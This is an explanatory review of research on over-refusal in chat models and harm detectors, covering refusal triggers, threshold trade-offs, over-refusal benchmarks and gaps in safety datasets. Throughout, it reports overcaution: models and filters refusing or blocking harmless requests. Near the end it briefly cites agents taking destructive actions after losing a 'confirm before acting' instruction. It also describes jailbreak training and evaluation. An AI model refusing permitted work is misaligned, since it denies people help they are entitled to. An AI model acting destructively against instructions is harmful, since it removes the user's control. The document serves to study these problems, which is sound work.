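Suppose "kill" appears in 60 harmful training prompts and no harmless ones. Going by that word alone, a detector would estimate a 100% probability of harm. If developers add 90 harmless prompts that contain "kill", the estimate falls to 60 in 150, or 40%, and the detector has to use the rest of the prompt to tell harmful from harmless. If they instead add 90,000 harmless prompts about cooking and travel that don't contain "kill", the estimate stays at 100%.

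### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines how training data cause over-refusal in chat models. It defines a refusal trigger as a harmless part of a harmful training prompt that the model comes to associate with refusing. In one example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the prompt also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training a model to refuse the whole prompt can make it more likely to refuse harmless requests that contain those phrases.

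To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it.

They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 to refuse the original harmful prompts. Training minimized

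loss = α · (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless prompts with answers)

where α sets the weight of the refusals. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless rewritten prompts, and versions of them that were progressively less similar to the training data.

| Test prompts | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Mixed (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
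| Same content, different words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals will refuse almost anything, so the α = 1 column is weak evidence for triggers. The mixed column is more informative. There, the model refused fewer prompts as they became less similar to the harmful ones, which is what the trigger explanation predicts. Xue and colleagues also found that, in Llama 2's internal representations, the ordinary questions it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This correlation doesn't prove that the triggers caused the refusals.

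For some borderline requests, refusal by more recent models seems to depend more on the kind of help requested than on the topic. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) collected requests that six models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Jordan had 265 of them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models never refused 263 of the new versions.

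### Detector blocks and written refusals

When a harmless request is refused, either a separate harm detector flagged it or the chat model declined it. Fixing a detector's false alarm means changing the detector's training data or threshold. A refusal written by the chat model usually comes from that model's own training, so it needs a different fix.

Jordan used the status codes that AI companies return with each response to separate prompts stopped by a detector from those declined by the model itself. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models. For Claude Opus 5, a detector stopped 794 prompts and the model declined another 790. Of the prompts the detector stopped, 517 were labeled harmless in their test sets.

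Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Jordan's results for the refusals that Opus 5 wrote itself are consistent with this. But users also encounter the detector's blocks, and a company that counts only written refusals would miss half the refusals in Jordan's data.

Blocking requests can also make a capable model look incompetent. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test of puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 attempts that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, lost about 41% of its items to refusals for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. More than 99% of the refusals from the four affected Claude models cited restrictions on cyber content.

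A small change in wording can determine whether a filter refuses a request. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one task, the filter refused 89% of calls to Opus 5.5 when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, although the order has no bearing on harm. The refusals came with no explanation, so the researchers could not trace the cause, and a trigger in the filter's training data is only one possibility.

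### How researchers test for over-refusal

Three public test sets contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming words or topics and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe ones. OR-Bench has about 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, with a harder subset called OR-Bench-Hard. Like XSTest, it also includes harmful prompts to identify models that comply with everything. PHTest also consists of generated prompts, and it separates harmless prompts from controversial ones.

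Jordan's August 2026 results show the share of prompts to which each model wrote a refusal. The second row gives the additional share for which a detector stopped Opus 5 before it finished answering.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest, harmless | PHTest, controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Opus 5, detector blocks | 1.2% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 12.4% |
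| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 5.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 2.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 5.8% |

XSTest no longer distinguishes these models well, since a refusal rate of 0.4% on 250 prompts is a single refusal. Earlier models refused far more. Llama 2, from 2023, refused 56% of the harmless prompts in another test, JailbreakBench, when Xue and colleagues ran it, compared with between 3% and 10% for Jordan's six models.

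This comparison is only rough because the two studies counted refusals differently. Xue and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", while Jordan had two language models judge each answer and counted it as a refusal only if both agreed that it was. Across all the test sets, phrase matching gives GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally, and phrase matching found a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%.

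A harm detector is no substitute for either method because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, it would correctly label a refusal "safe".

A model with a low refusal rate on general tests can also have a high one in specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 91.7% of attempts, though it used only 12 such prompts, with five attempts each. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 failed 258 questions on the medical exam MedQA, including 215 that three other models had all answered correctly. On the questions it did answer, Fable 5 was at least as accurate as those models on every test in the study.

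### Prompts with disputed labels

The accuracy of an over-refusal score depends on how accurately the test labels prompts as harmless. Every model in Jordan's comparison refused PHTest's controversial prompts more often than its harmless ones, and Haiku 4.5 refused them more than three times as often. If a test labeled both groups harmless, a cautious model would have a much higher over-refusal score than it does on PHTest's harmless prompts alone.

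OR-Bench-Hard may have a particular problem with labels because it contains prompts that strong models still tend to refuse. Selecting prompts this way collects real mistakes by the models, but also prompts that were never harmless. Suppose 2% of a large collection labelled "harmless" is actually harmful, and that models refuse 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. The share of harmful prompts among the refused ones would be

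(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

A low rate of labelling errors in the full collection could therefore become a high rate in the hard subset. Some researchers screen the prompts again before using them. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a manually filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts.

A policy can also require refusals that users would call mistakes. The instructions for Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons detectors called for flagging any conversation in which someone teaches the chatbot a cipher, whatever the message says, because attackers use ciphers to hide requests. A child's secret code would count as harmful under that rule. Training on more harmless examples wouldn't prevent such refusals unless the developers also changed the rule.

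### Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous

Developers can weaken a refusal trigger by training the model on harmless prompts that contain it. Xue and colleagues tested this on the uncensored Llama 3 model. They trained it to refuse harmful prompts and added harmless examples, either about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset or 248 samples built from the refusal triggers.

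| Measure | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 trigger-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School math problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The trigger-based set led to far fewer refusals with about one-ninetieth as many examples, but it also let more attacks through. The paper says the method reduced refusals to below the starting level, but all three refusal rates in the table ended higher than they started.

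The general examples may have been an unusually weak comparison. A model that refuses 96% of school math problems has learned to refuse nearly everything, which suggests that the refusal examples overwhelmed the others during training. A second experiment, which used reinforcement learning, avoids this problem. The model trained with general examples refused no math problems and only 6.7% of ordinary requests, but it still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard. The trigger-based set lowered that last rate to 57.1%, while attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. General examples can therefore keep a model helpful on ordinary requests but fail to teach it to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

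The added examples also have to stay close to the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues replaced the trigger-based samples with versions that could leave out one detail, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%.

#### Harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks

A prompt's form, as well as its words, can trigger refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two small Llama 3 models on jailbreaks. They had each model answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times and judged the answers by a vote of three harm detectors. The training pool paired each prompt that had worked at least once, but not every time, with one of the model's own safe answers.

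Another version of the training alternated these jailbreaks with harmless prompts that shared their features, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The table gives results for the larger model, trained on the jailbreaks that had worked most often.

| Measure | Before training | Jailbreaks only | With harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 11.5% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 22.4% | 83.8% | 49.0% |
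| Plain harmless prompts refused | 4.5% | 32.0% | 14.3% |

The same amount of training on plain harmless prompts raised refusals of the look-alikes only to 32.4%, so the jailbreak data caused most of the increase. Mixing the look-alikes into the training data reversed more than half of that increase, but the model still refused about twice as many of them as before training. Using a random half of the jailbreak pool instead of the hardest half reduced refusals further, to 30.0%, but jailbreaks then succeeded 7.9% of the time.

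#### FakeHarm and boundary pairs

Over-refusal can also spread far beyond the subject of the training data. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. When they trained it only on refusal examples, its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 84.8% on the targeted prompts, and from 2% to 74% on XSTest's safe prompts, which mostly have nothing to do with political persuasion.

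To correct this, the team built FakeHarm, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. It covers 18 types, including words with two meanings, violent figures of speech, violent verbs applied to harmless targets, questions about historical atrocities, and requests for a fictional character's private details. A generator produced 12,175 prompts. The team removed 157 that the WildGuard detector classified as harmful and another 63 for which Qwen3-8B did not give a verified answer, leaving 11,955 prompts with answers.

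Both filters could remove useful examples. If WildGuard relies on the same alarming words as the model in training, it may discard the harmless prompts that would best correct over-refusal. The second filter drops prompts that the model refuses, which are examples of the behavior the team wants to change. The filters removed less than 2% of the prompts, so the loss is probably small. The uneven mix of prompt types may matter more. Words with two meanings, figures of speech and safe targets make up 62% of the collection, while several other types have fewer than 100 prompts each.

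Adding FakeHarm reduced over-refusal on XSTest, but the paper is inconsistent about how it affected harmful answers. According to the text, they also became less common, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero.

The team's other remedy was to write pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one that the model was supposed to refuse. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data cut the model's refusals of harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Its refusals of prompts it was supposed to refuse also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Many people would consider the second Border Force request ordinary political speech, and López-Ávila and colleagues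 acknowledge that where to draw the line is a value judgment for whoever deploys the model.

In a later comparison, the pairs had only a local effect. They reduced refusals near the political boundary from 53.0% to 4.6% but left the XSTest refusal rate at 13.2%. A developer who wants to prevent over-refusal in both medicine and politics would probably need pairs for each.

The source of the answers may also affect over-refusal. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when an existing dataset's answers to harmless prompts were replaced with Qwen3-8B's own verified answers, though unsafe answers increased modestly. The two sets of prompts were nearly identical, but the new answers also went through an extra check, so either the new source or the check may have reduced over-refusal.

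#### Rules for permitted content

Harm detectors benefit from the same kind of data. In "Constitutional Classifiers", Anthropic tested this by leaving out the examples generated from the list of permitted topics while keeping a fixed pool of other harmless conversations. Including the permitted-topic examples improved the detectors' resistance to jailbreaks by over 40%.

Harmless examples help a detector catch harm, probably because the team set each detector's threshold to keep false alarms below a limit. If a detector gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, it needs a high threshold to meet that limit, and more jailbreaks then score below it and go undetected. Better harmless examples lower the scores of innocent questions, so the threshold can be lower and the detector can catch more jailbreaks.

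The team also removed harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harms unrelated to chemistry from the permitted list, one at a time. Each removal made the detectors worse. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false alarms by adding permitted categories that an earlier detector had wrongly flagged.

### Moving the threshold

A small invented example shows how missed harm and false alarms depend on each other. A detector gives these scores to ten prompts:

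| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Harmless | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

Three possible thresholds give these error rates:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.35 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

One harmful prompt scores 0.40, lower than two harmless ones at 0.50 and 0.70, so no threshold brings both error rates to zero, and the operator has to choose which errors to accept.

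New training data can change the scores themselves. Suppose the harmless prompts at 0.70 and 0.50 contain the words "kill" and "shoot", and retraining on harmless prompts with those words lowers the two scores to 0.30 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.35 would then separate the two groups. But retraining may also lower the score of a harmful prompt. If the harmful prompt at 0.40 fell to 0.25, it would again score below a harmless prompt, and no threshold could avoid both errors.

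### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that any attempt to reduce missed harm will necessarily make a system less useful, slower or more likely to reject harmless content. They argue that language is ambiguous and that attackers disguise harmful requests as harmless ones. Medical and legal discussions also share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests.

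The researchers tested 22 detector setups on five sets of harmless or harmless-looking prompts and five sets of attacks, and none did best on everything. Microsoft's Azure filter had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on PHTest but only 0.010 on one of the attack sets, as expected of a filter that rarely flags anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed well against attacks when asked to reason step by step, but it took about eight seconds per prompt.

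These results don't prove the hypothesis. No tested system was best at everything, but a better one could still exist, and the systems date from 2024 and early 2025. Some of the paper's results are also evidence against the hypothesis. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a more detailed policy, its F1 rose by 2.8 to 9.2 points on the five attack sets and fell by at most 0.6 points on any harmless set. Enkrypt AI, which employs the researchers, sells a detector that beat one competitor on all ten sets and was faster. The company has an interest in that result, but if it is accurate, the competitor could have improved on every set and in speed at the same time.

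The experiments with training data suggest that poor data cause part of the trade-off. The permitted-topic examples let Anthropic's detectors stop more jailbreaks within the same limit on false alarms. Some false alarms also came from the detectors' limited understanding of chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam, and 26.1% of the much harder ones from GPQA. Larger detectors generally made fewer of these mistakes while stopping attacks equally well. Anthropic's later detectors also refused less live traffic and showed fewer serious weaknesses than their predecessors.

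However, most of the remedies for chat models also led the models to comply with more harmful requests. This happened with the trigger-based examples, the jailbreak look-alikes and the political pairs, all of which reduced over-refusal. Xue and colleagues see an inherent tension, because a model that refuses more broadly stops more attacks but also rejects more harmless requests with the same surface features. Their results are compatible with a trade-off that better data can reduce but not remove.

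The two positions partly concern different things. If a fixed detector's scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap, any threshold change that catches more harmful prompts also flags more harmless ones. Developers can reduce the overlap with better data or a more capable detector, but some of it remains because people with different intentions can send the same prompt. For example, a pest controller and a poisoner can ask exactly the same question about rat poison, and a detector that sees only the question has to treat them alike, however good its training data are.

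## Measuring what a safety dataset covers and what it misses

Better training data can reduce both missed harm and over-refusal, but the improvement tends to be limited to texts similar to the examples developers add. A detector's performance in use therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well its dataset represents the texts it will process. Dataset descriptions usually report harm categories and languages, but coverage also depends on phrasing, conversation length, and setting, such as a chatbot or an agent that controls software.

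Phrasing alone can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a test in which chat models received each harmful request in five forms with the same meaning. For roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the requests, a model refused some forms and complied with others. On average, a single form exposed 53% of the failures that all five exposed together, and three forms exposed 85%. The five forms are not a random sample of what users might write, so these figures don't estimate how much an ordinary test misses.

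Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru report in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) that conversation length matters too. In an early study, a chatbot from 2023 gave unsafe answers to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. In 2026, other researchers found that newer models resisted most single-message attacks, but attacks spread over several messages still got harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Agents can also cause harm through actions, such as deleting files or sending emails.

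### A large total with nearly empty cells

Suppose a developer advertises a dataset of 100,000 harmful examples in six categories and five languages. This invented grid shows how many examples each combination has:

| Category | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41,000 | 2,600 | 900 | 300 | 40 |
| Violence | 22,000 | 1,100 | 60 | 12 | 9 |
| Fraud | 14,000 | 700 | 35 | 5 | 8 |
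| Sexual content | 7,500 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 6,000 | 45 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Weapons | 3,500 | 40 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

The advertisement is accurate, but 94% of the examples are in English. Nineteen of the 30 cells have fewer than 100 examples each and only 400 in total. A detector would learn very little from this dataset about fraud in Hindi or violence in Thai.

One simple measure of coverage is the share of cells with at least k examples:

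coverage(k) = (cells with at least k examples) / (all cells)

Coverage of this grid is 97% if a cell counts as covered with one example, 37% if it needs 100, and 27% if it needs 1,000. A developer who only lists the categories and languages present is using the one-example standard.

An overall test score can hide the same problem. If a detector catches 95% of harmful texts in English and 40% in the other languages, its recall on a test set with these proportions is

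0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 40% = 91.7%

Adding five phrasings, two conversation lengths and two settings turns the 30 cells into 600, with an average of 167 examples each. Developers can't fill every cell, and some don't need filling. *SoSBench* (2025), a set of 3,000 hazardous requests in six scientific fields, has 500 requests per field but doesn't spread them evenly across types of risk. Chemistry rarely involves sexual content or fraud, for example, and requests that combined them would be contrived. A developer has to decide which combinations matter before treating an empty cell as a gap.

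### Counting examples against a taxonomy

Counts like these can reveal gaps in a whole field of research. *SafetyPrompts*, a review by Röttger and colleagues, covers 144 open datasets. Of these, 53 address safety in general, 33 social bias, 25 one narrow aspect of safety and 23 models' values. The remaining ten have other purposes, such as building moderation systems for chatbots.

The languages were even less balanced. Of the 144 datasets, 113 were entirely in English and ten entirely in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each, and the other 16 combined English with at least one other language. One dataset covered 106 languages by automatically translating English test cases, while the other 143 together covered only 31. The review ends in December 2024. Its search relied partly on suggestions from Twitter and Reddit, so it may have missed datasets from researchers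 who don't publish in English.

The number of texts in a dataset is also a poor measure of their variety. HolisticBias, one of the datasets in the review, has about 460,000 test cases, but its makers produced them by inserting some 600 descriptions of people into 26 sentence templates. The dataset therefore covers many descriptions of people but few ways of phrasing a sentence about them.

Category counts have a similar weakness in tests for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 such tests against ten categories of risk. The tests covered the categories broadly, but the paper found that category counts often overstated how thoroughly the tests examined a risk.

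They also ran twelve models on four tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models alike. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the four tests covered three different risks, and a model that refuses harmful tasks may still obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A good result on one risk is therefore weak evidence about another.

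### Written in the language or translated into it

Onuoha and colleagues searched for safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French and found 20 datasets. They examined each language's portion of a dataset separately, because a description of the whole dataset can hide large differences between languages. The table shows the kind of data available. "Native" means text that people originally wrote in the language.

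| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, but only partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

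Sixteen of the 18 cells have some data, but only ten have native data. The amount of text that exists in a language doesn't fully explain the gaps. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected tweets around an election, while French, which has far more text online, relies on translated data.

The native data in Hausa and Swahili come almost entirely from Twitter and mostly concern hate and abuse. Translated data cover more harms, but they reproduce what English speakers wrote. Onuoha and colleagues are most concerned about self-harm and sexual content, because people often discuss these through idioms and euphemisms that a translated prompt would not contain. Their argument is plausible, but they did not train detectors on the two kinds of data to measure the difference.

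Translation quality also varies between languages, even when they are translated the same way. UbuntuGuard, a dataset for African languages, translated written policies and conversations from English and scored the results automatically, with 70 as the lowest acceptable score. The Swahili policies scored 93.3 and the Hausa policies 66.4. The Hausa conversations also scored 93.3, so the problem was limited to the policies. UbuntuGuard released the Hausa policies anyway. One native speaker per language had checked 20 pairs of texts.

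Totals can be misleading in other ways. One collection of Swahili political tweets has 101,014 labelled items, but it combines three older collections, and another dataset takes its Swahili tweets from the same three. Adding up the datasets' totals therefore counts many tweets more than once. For Hausa, the paper on the jailbreak dataset TukaBench describes 986 prompts, but the public release has 300.

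Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that one person assessed each language portion and that their search was not exhaustive. Some empty cells may therefore reflect datasets they didn't find.

### Functional tests

A dataset can have thousands of examples in a category and still lack a common way of expressing the harm. Functional tests can reveal such gaps by checking one specific ability at a time. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of these tests for hate speech detectors.

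The team listed 59 abilities, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts and clear labels. They left out humor, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Most cases came from templates that the team filled with the names of seven groups. Five annotators judged every case, and the team dropped the unclear ones and any others from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

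The table shows the share of cases that three detectors labelled correctly. One is a language model that the team trained on a dataset of about 25,000 tweets. The others are commercial products, Perspective API and SiftNinja.

| Test | Correct label | Trained on tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 43.9% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
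| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All 29 tests | | 63.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

These systems are now old, but the results show why functional tests need both hateful and non-hateful text. SiftNinja passed the negation test mainly because it flagged very little text, including only 9% of all the hateful cases. Perspective flagged every direct threat, but it also flagged almost all negated hate as hateful.

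The tests can also point to missing training data. The detector trained on tweets correctly classified 35% of the template cases aimed at women and about 70% of those aimed at each of the other six groups. A second detector, with the same design but different training tweets, correctly classified 52% of the cases aimed at women and did worst on those aimed at disabled people, at 37%. Because the designs were the same, the training data probably caused much of the difference. A developer could add examples of the cases a detector gets wrong, though Röttger and colleagues warn that the new examples may introduce other biases.

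They also warn that passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness, and it may have others that no test covers. For instance, the tests leave out conversations and hate aimed at a combination of characteristics, such as abuse of Black women.

Some tests don't carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the method to ten languages but dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. Using the same tests in every language makes results easier to compare but leaves out forms of hate that exist in only one language.

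### Diversity and repeated material

Embeddings can reveal repetition without someone having to design a test for it, because researchers can look for crowded and empty regions among them. *RACC* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model's internal representations. The method first divides a reference set of prompts into clusters and then calculates

cluster coverage = (clusters that the test set reaches) / (all clusters)

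A low value means the test prompts cover only a few subjects. The measure counts a cluster as covered if it contains at least one test prompt, so the value can be high even when some clusters contain very few prompts, as in the grid.

Developers can also compare datasets by plotting their embeddings. *SoSBench* reports that AdvBench and StrongReject, two widely used collections of harmful requests, cover few of the regions that its own science requests occupy. That is unsurprising for a specialist dataset, but it confirms that developers can't rely on those two collections for scientific hazards. Embeddings are less useful for checking whether a dataset has the right contrasts, because a detector needs examples of both "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", and their embeddings may lie close together.

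Some practitioners report a lot of repetition in the datasets they reuse. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse datasets for attacking language models. One said that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of the same few. Another found that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. These are individual impressions from a group of mostly academics, including 15 doctoral students.

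Reusing old datasets spreads this repetition to new ones. In the *SafetyPrompts* review, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. The new datasets usually keep the old categories too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who reused datasets seldom questioned the definitions of harm in them. Of the 22 people they interviewed, 19 worked only with single messages, so their datasets could not cover harms that develop over a conversation.

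Near-duplicates make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If n prompts fall into groups of m similar ones, the effective number of prompts is about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if every prompt in a group gives the same result. If AdvBench's 520 prompts formed groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, they would give about as much information as 153 independent prompts. With a correlation of 1, they would give about as much as 21, one for each group. The group size and correlation are illustrative, and developers would have to estimate both from their own test results.

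### Unseen categories and unseen prompts

The methods so far examine the dataset, but a gap in it matters less if a detector can recognize harms missing from its training data. Researchers can test this by training the detector without one harm category and then testing it on that category, much as leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out a source.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes such a test with WildGuardMix. The researchers removed four randomly chosen topics and trained a small detector on the rest. On three of the removed topics, it did about as well as a detector trained on everything, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. Copyright violations are probably harder to infer from other harms, since a request for the text of a novel contains nothing violent or hateful.

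This test was fairly easy because most of WildGuardMix came from one synthetic process. The removed topics probably had much the same style as the remaining ones, whereas a new harm in real use would also be described in unfamiliar wording.

Newly written prompts are a harder test for detectors than prompts from public datasets. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared detectors on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

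Every detector in the published comparison was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. But a detector that flags very little scores better on the public set, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. The last two columns correct for this by using the study's published totals to estimate the share of harmful prompts that each detector caught.

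| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

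The large drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain after the correction, but Llama Guard 3's apparent 26-point drop disappears because the model missed most harmful prompts in both sets.

The figures don't explain why the better detectors did so much worse on the new prompts. They may have trained on some of the public ones, or the new style may have been unfamiliar. Some of the new labels are also debatable. In one prompt, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's database, which could be a scam or a routine question. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favor attacks expected to succeed, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the new set. Even so, high scores on public datasets did not predict well how these detectors handled disguised requests.

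### Comparison with real traffic

A dataset can be diverse and still differ from what users write. In the *SafetyPrompts* review, about half the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves, and very few consisted of natural conversations with chatbots. Röttger and colleagues point out that the growing number of jailbreak datasets may represent skilled attackers but not vulnerable people who come to harm without bad intent.

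Kaur measured how far AdvBench and HarmBench are from real use by comparing their prompts with 9,089 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts scored 0.19 for embedding similarity with one another but only 0.055 with the real messages. A method based on word counts gave nearly the same result.

Some of this difference is inevitable. Most users ask for harmless things, so any collection of harmful requests will differ from ordinary chat. Comparing the test prompts with ordinary chat is more useful for judging false alarms, which depend on how a detector handles ordinary messages. To judge missed harm, researchers would have to compare the prompts with real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

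### Harms that nobody listed

Every count of gaps depends on a list of categories that someone wrote, and that list can hide both missing and existing data. The invented grid has no row for stalking, so it would show no gap even if the dataset contained no examples of stalking. Kenya's AI safety institute has contributed Swahili tests of fraud by agents, but the table of African and French data leaves them out because fraud is outside the study's six categories.

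Automatic clustering doesn't remove this dependence. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) sorted prompts from several safety tests into six clusters and had a language model name them using the categories of Aegis 2.0. The model had instructions to choose "Other" for anything that didn't fit, but it never did. Perhaps everything fitted, or perhaps the model was biased towards the names it had been given. Either way, a harm absent from all the tests could not have formed a cluster.

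Researchers can expand the list of cases a dataset covers by consulting people who deal with the harm or by studying what users do. Several interviewees for *HateCheck* complained that moderation systems flagged people who quoted hate speech to condemn it. The team added tests for this, and Perspective failed most of them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one team that used 22 categories chosen in advance and another that grouped real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and found six types of risk. Grouping real attempts can reveal unexpected harms, although the researchers still decide where each conversation belongs.

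Incident reports can add harms that no collection of malicious requests would include, because some harms occur without an attack or a harmful request. For example, when an agent's working history gets too long, its software may replace it with a summary, which can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues include this risk in their taxonomy and cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions.

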